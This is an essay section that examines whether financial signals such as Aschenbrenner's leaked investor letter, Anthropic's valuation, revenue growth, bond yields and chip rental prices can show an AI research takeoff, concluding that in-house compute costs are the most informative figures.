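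Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays also forecast revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a check of the essays that a reader had Claude do in March, called this their clearest miss, since the best figure at that point was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with three months to go, "doesn't seem that bad". That seems fair, but neither verdict strengthens or weakens the argument about automated research.

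### Aschenbrenner's letter to investors

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports on a leaked letter to investors of more than 160 pages, dated 24 November 2026. In it, Aschenbrenner told them to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn over a trillion dollars a year by the end of 2027.

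The projection rests on an argument about research, which 晓静 (2026) describes in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a report for Tencent. Aschenbrenner starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. He infers that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as they used to, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. His fund's model then projects as much progress in 2027 as in two to six years at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three years.

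Revenue lags behind AI progress because businesses take time to adopt new tools. According to 凤凰网, threefold progress corresponds to $6.3 trillion of combined revenue in what Aschenbrenner calls a naive model. Allowing for the adoption delay reduces the figure to about $2 trillion, and the main forecast is lower still. The same assumption about AI progress can therefore give revenue figures that differ by a factor of six, depending on how quickly customers are expected to respond.

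Aschenbrenner calculates revenue based on AI progress, so the revenue can't be evidence for that progress. A reader who has already taken METR's estimate into account would count it twice by treating the revenue as further evidence. The letter also projects that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research by June 2027 and 95% by November, but Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he assumed this curve and did not fit it to data.

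He also reaches a trillion dollars by supposing that 50,000 people use Claude as heavily as Anthropic's researchers do, at about $20 million each per year. 虎嗅网 points out that he gives no data on whether anyone else could use Claude that heavily, and that he values the researchers' use at list prices, which may be ten times what it costs Anthropic. Researchers who had to pay list prices would presumably use much less.

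Aschenbrenner has a large stake in being right. His fund's largest private investment is about $5 billion of Anthropic, which has risen almost fifteenfold since early 2025. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) reports that his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. He was also writing to investors in a fund that had just lost 65% in three months, though it was still up 88.5% for the year and was not accepting new money.

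He may still be sincere. He has a good reason to think hard about forecasts he bets on, and he was early in predicting how much companies would spend on AI. But a fund manager in his position would probably write an optimistic letter whether or not a takeoff was coming, so the letter's likelihood ratio is low. His dates for automated research would be much better evidence if they came true. For example, if an outside evaluator found in June 2027 that Claude was doing half of Anthropic's research without supervision, that would establish something a revenue figure could not.

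### Valuations and capital spending

When Anthropic floated on the stock market in autumn 2026, investors valued it at $1.28 trillion on the first day. It is tempting to work backwards from this to the probability that investors give a takeoff. If the company is worth *N* without a takeoff and *W* with one, and investors give a takeoff probability *p*, then ignoring interest and risk:

$$\text{price} = pW + (1-p)N$$

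The trouble is that nobody knows *N* or *W*:

| Value without a takeoff | Value to shareholders with a takeoff | Implied probability of a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $20 trillion | 0.4% |
| $0.8 trillion | $20 trillion | 2.5% |
| $0.8 trillion | $5 trillion | 11% |
| $0.8 trillion | $2 trillion | 40% |

The case in the last row is plausible. A government might take over a company that was about to build superintelligence, or tax away most of its gains. Shareholders would then get little extra from a takeoff, even if they had correctly predicted it.

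Many investors don't seem to be making this calculation. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts before the flotation what mattered to them. An S&P analyst said the question of whether a company might end civilisation doesn't come up in meetings. Another said the focus was on the revenue opportunity, and investors may even welcome talk of dangerous AI, because companies and governments would have to buy more AI to defend themselves. Warnings about superintelligence can therefore raise the share price even if investors don't believe it will arrive.

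*Finance and AI Timelines* tried to infer investors' beliefs from valuations. OpenAI was then valued at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. Safe Superintelligence had promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The essay argued that the three companies had similar chances of building superintelligence but very different chances of becoming the next Google or Facebook, so investors were probably betting on ordinary products. It took Nvidia's high valuation as further evidence of this, because a superhuman AI could design its own chips and wouldn't need Nvidia's engineers.

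This reading of investors may well have been right, but it was a poor predictor of what happened next. The essay predicted that within 12 to 18 months, investors would push AI companies away from automating research and towards profitable products such as customer service agents. Anthropic instead made its money largely from coding agents, which its researchers also use to speed up their own work. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite having been worth a quarter as much.

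Another problem with the Nvidia argument is that a takeoff could push the company's shares up or down, depending on how far ahead investors look. According to 虎嗅网, Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia to sell more chips over the next year or two than the market thinks, but he does not expect it to survive in its present form for more than a few years.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI research. In July 2026, AI stocks that Aschenbrenner's fund held with borrowed money fell by more than 30% in a month. The fund's lenders demanded cash, and it sold much of its public portfolio to the trading firm Citadel, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). About a day later, the US Federal Reserve announced that it was leaving interest rates unchanged, and the stocks the fund had sold rose by 15% to 29%.

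Capital spending is a little more informative, because it buys chips and power stations that a takeoff would use. But companies spend on data centres because they expect demand, so the spending is mostly evidence of what they believe. Much of the money also comes from inside the industry. When a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, both report impressive figures. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate by the bank UBS that one such loop, between Nvidia and OpenAI, accounts for about 13% of Nvidia's 2026 revenue. That revenue is real, but it will last only as long as the companies in the loop can keep raising money.

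### The case for watching revenue

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model to pass a test more easily than it can get customers to pay for the model. Competition from free models also holds prices down, so revenue is more likely to understate AI's usefulness than to exaggerate it.

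Growth was also accelerating. Frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, which would be 81-fold growth over a year at the same pace. We'd expect roughly this pattern if AI were improving at an increasing rate.

Todd also saw that the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company sped up, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. For example, if the smaller of two companies has a tenth of their combined revenue and grows tenfold a year while the larger grows threefold, the total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second. Todd suggested watching whether Anthropic could keep up its pace after overtaking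 OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, equivalent to about 4.4-fold growth a year. That was far below its peak growth rate, even though METR's assessment, made over roughly the same months, found that technical progress had sped up. A shortage of chips may have limited sales, as Todd had expected. If so, revenue growth reflected the supply of chips at least as much as the quality of the models.

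A stronger argument for watching revenue is that it pays for compute, so it helps cause progress whether or not it is good evidence of progress. According to Aschenbrenner's letter, Anthropic uses about $3.3 billion of compute a month, and its third-quarter revenue was about $5.6 billion a month. A company in that position can keep running large experiments even if investors lose interest. It may still need outside money to expand, because new data centres have to be paid for years before they earn anything. 虎嗅网 cites a warning from the head of the Bank for International Settlements that the largest technology companies now invest more than their operations bring in and increasingly rely on borrowing.

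This matters most for scenarios that need more chips, because in a software intelligence explosion revenue would only have to cover electricity and rent.

### Interest rates and the price of chips

*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, tries to extract a forecast from market interest rates. It argues that real rates (interest after inflation) should rise if people expect powerful AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich soon or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

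A standard equation in economics expresses this:

$$\text{real interest rate} = \text{impatience} + \text{yearly risk of extinction} + \gamma \times \text{growth}$$

Growth here means growth in consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, a γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction were 5%, the rate would be 8%.

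The argument is appealing because bond markets are enormous, so a mistake this large should be profitable to correct, and because the prediction doesn't depend on which company wins or whether its shareholders keep the gains. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023, they concluded from low long-term real rates that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the coming decades.

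But the effect is much smaller when people are unsure. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30% in five years, a ten-year bond would have to pay an average of 17% a year, with 3% for the first five years and 31% for the next five. A promise of a dollar in ten years would be worth 18 cents today with the jump and 74 cents without it, because an extra dollar matters little to people who have become so rich. If people gave the jump only a 10% chance, the promise would be worth about 68.5 cents, which corresponds to a yield of 3.8%.

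A 10% chance of the largest economic change in history would thus raise the ten-year rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can move rates by that much, and heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise them without any takeoff. Stable bond markets are therefore only weak evidence against a takeoff, but a jump of several percentage points in many countries at once, with no fiscal crisis to explain it, would be fairly strong evidence for one.

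Traders also may not correct a mistake. An investor who bets on extinction can't collect, and one who bets on explosive growth gets paid when money matters least. Someone who is right about AI can also run out of cash before the bet pays off, as Aschenbrenner nearly did.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, lower yields mean that investors expected slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or vast abundance had become less likely.

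Growing belief in a takeoff would have the opposite effect. Investors may still have thought AI was useful, because a release moves prices only if it differs from what they expected, and even an impressive model can fall short of expectations. The sample is also small, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. Even if Andrews and Farboodi measured the reaction perfectly, their result would show what bond investors thought in 2023 and 2024, shortly before models improved faster than nearly everyone had forecast.

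The rental price of chips may be a better price to watch. In his spring essay, Todd reasons that as AI improves, a chip's rental price should approach the value of the work AI can do on it. An Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten copies of a GPT-5-level model. If each copy could do the work of an office worker paid $50 an hour, the chip would produce $500 of work an hour, so its rental price could rise far above $2.

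Chip rents used to fall by about 30% a year as newer chips came out. They rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, and 虎嗅网 reports that the price Anthropic pays SpaceX to rent a large block of chips went up by about 60% in October. Popular coding tools and slow construction could explain increases of this size. A rent of $50 an hour for the same chip would be much harder to explain unless AI were doing far more valuable work.

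### What financial figures can show

Financial data are good evidence about adoption and funding limits. If customers renew their contracts at higher prices after the novelty has worn off, the product probably helps them. A fall in revenue together with a closed bond market would make it hard for any company to double its stock of chips, which would count against scenarios that depend on much more compute.

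Financial projections can't show whether each gain in AI ability is producing the next, because customers pay for what a model does, regardless of how it was developed. Two companies could sell identical models at the same price even if one built its model with 10,000 people and the other with ten people and a million AI agents.

The most useful numbers in a company's accounts are therefore about costs. According to 新智元's report of the letter, Anthropic's monthly compute spending includes $1.91 billion for training and experiments and $420 million for its own staff's use of Claude. That would make staff use about 18% of the two combined. Its share of the whole research budget is probably lower, because that budget also includes wages and some of the staff using Claude aren't researchers.

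Both figures are far below the 50% that Cunningham and colleagues' method requires for a self-sustaining loop. At 18%, each index point would add only about 3–5% to research effort, compared with their threshold of 15%. But the in-house figure grew almost tenfold between the first half of the year and the third quarter. Another two or three quarters of these accounts, broken down the same way, would be stronger evidence than trillion-dollar projections.
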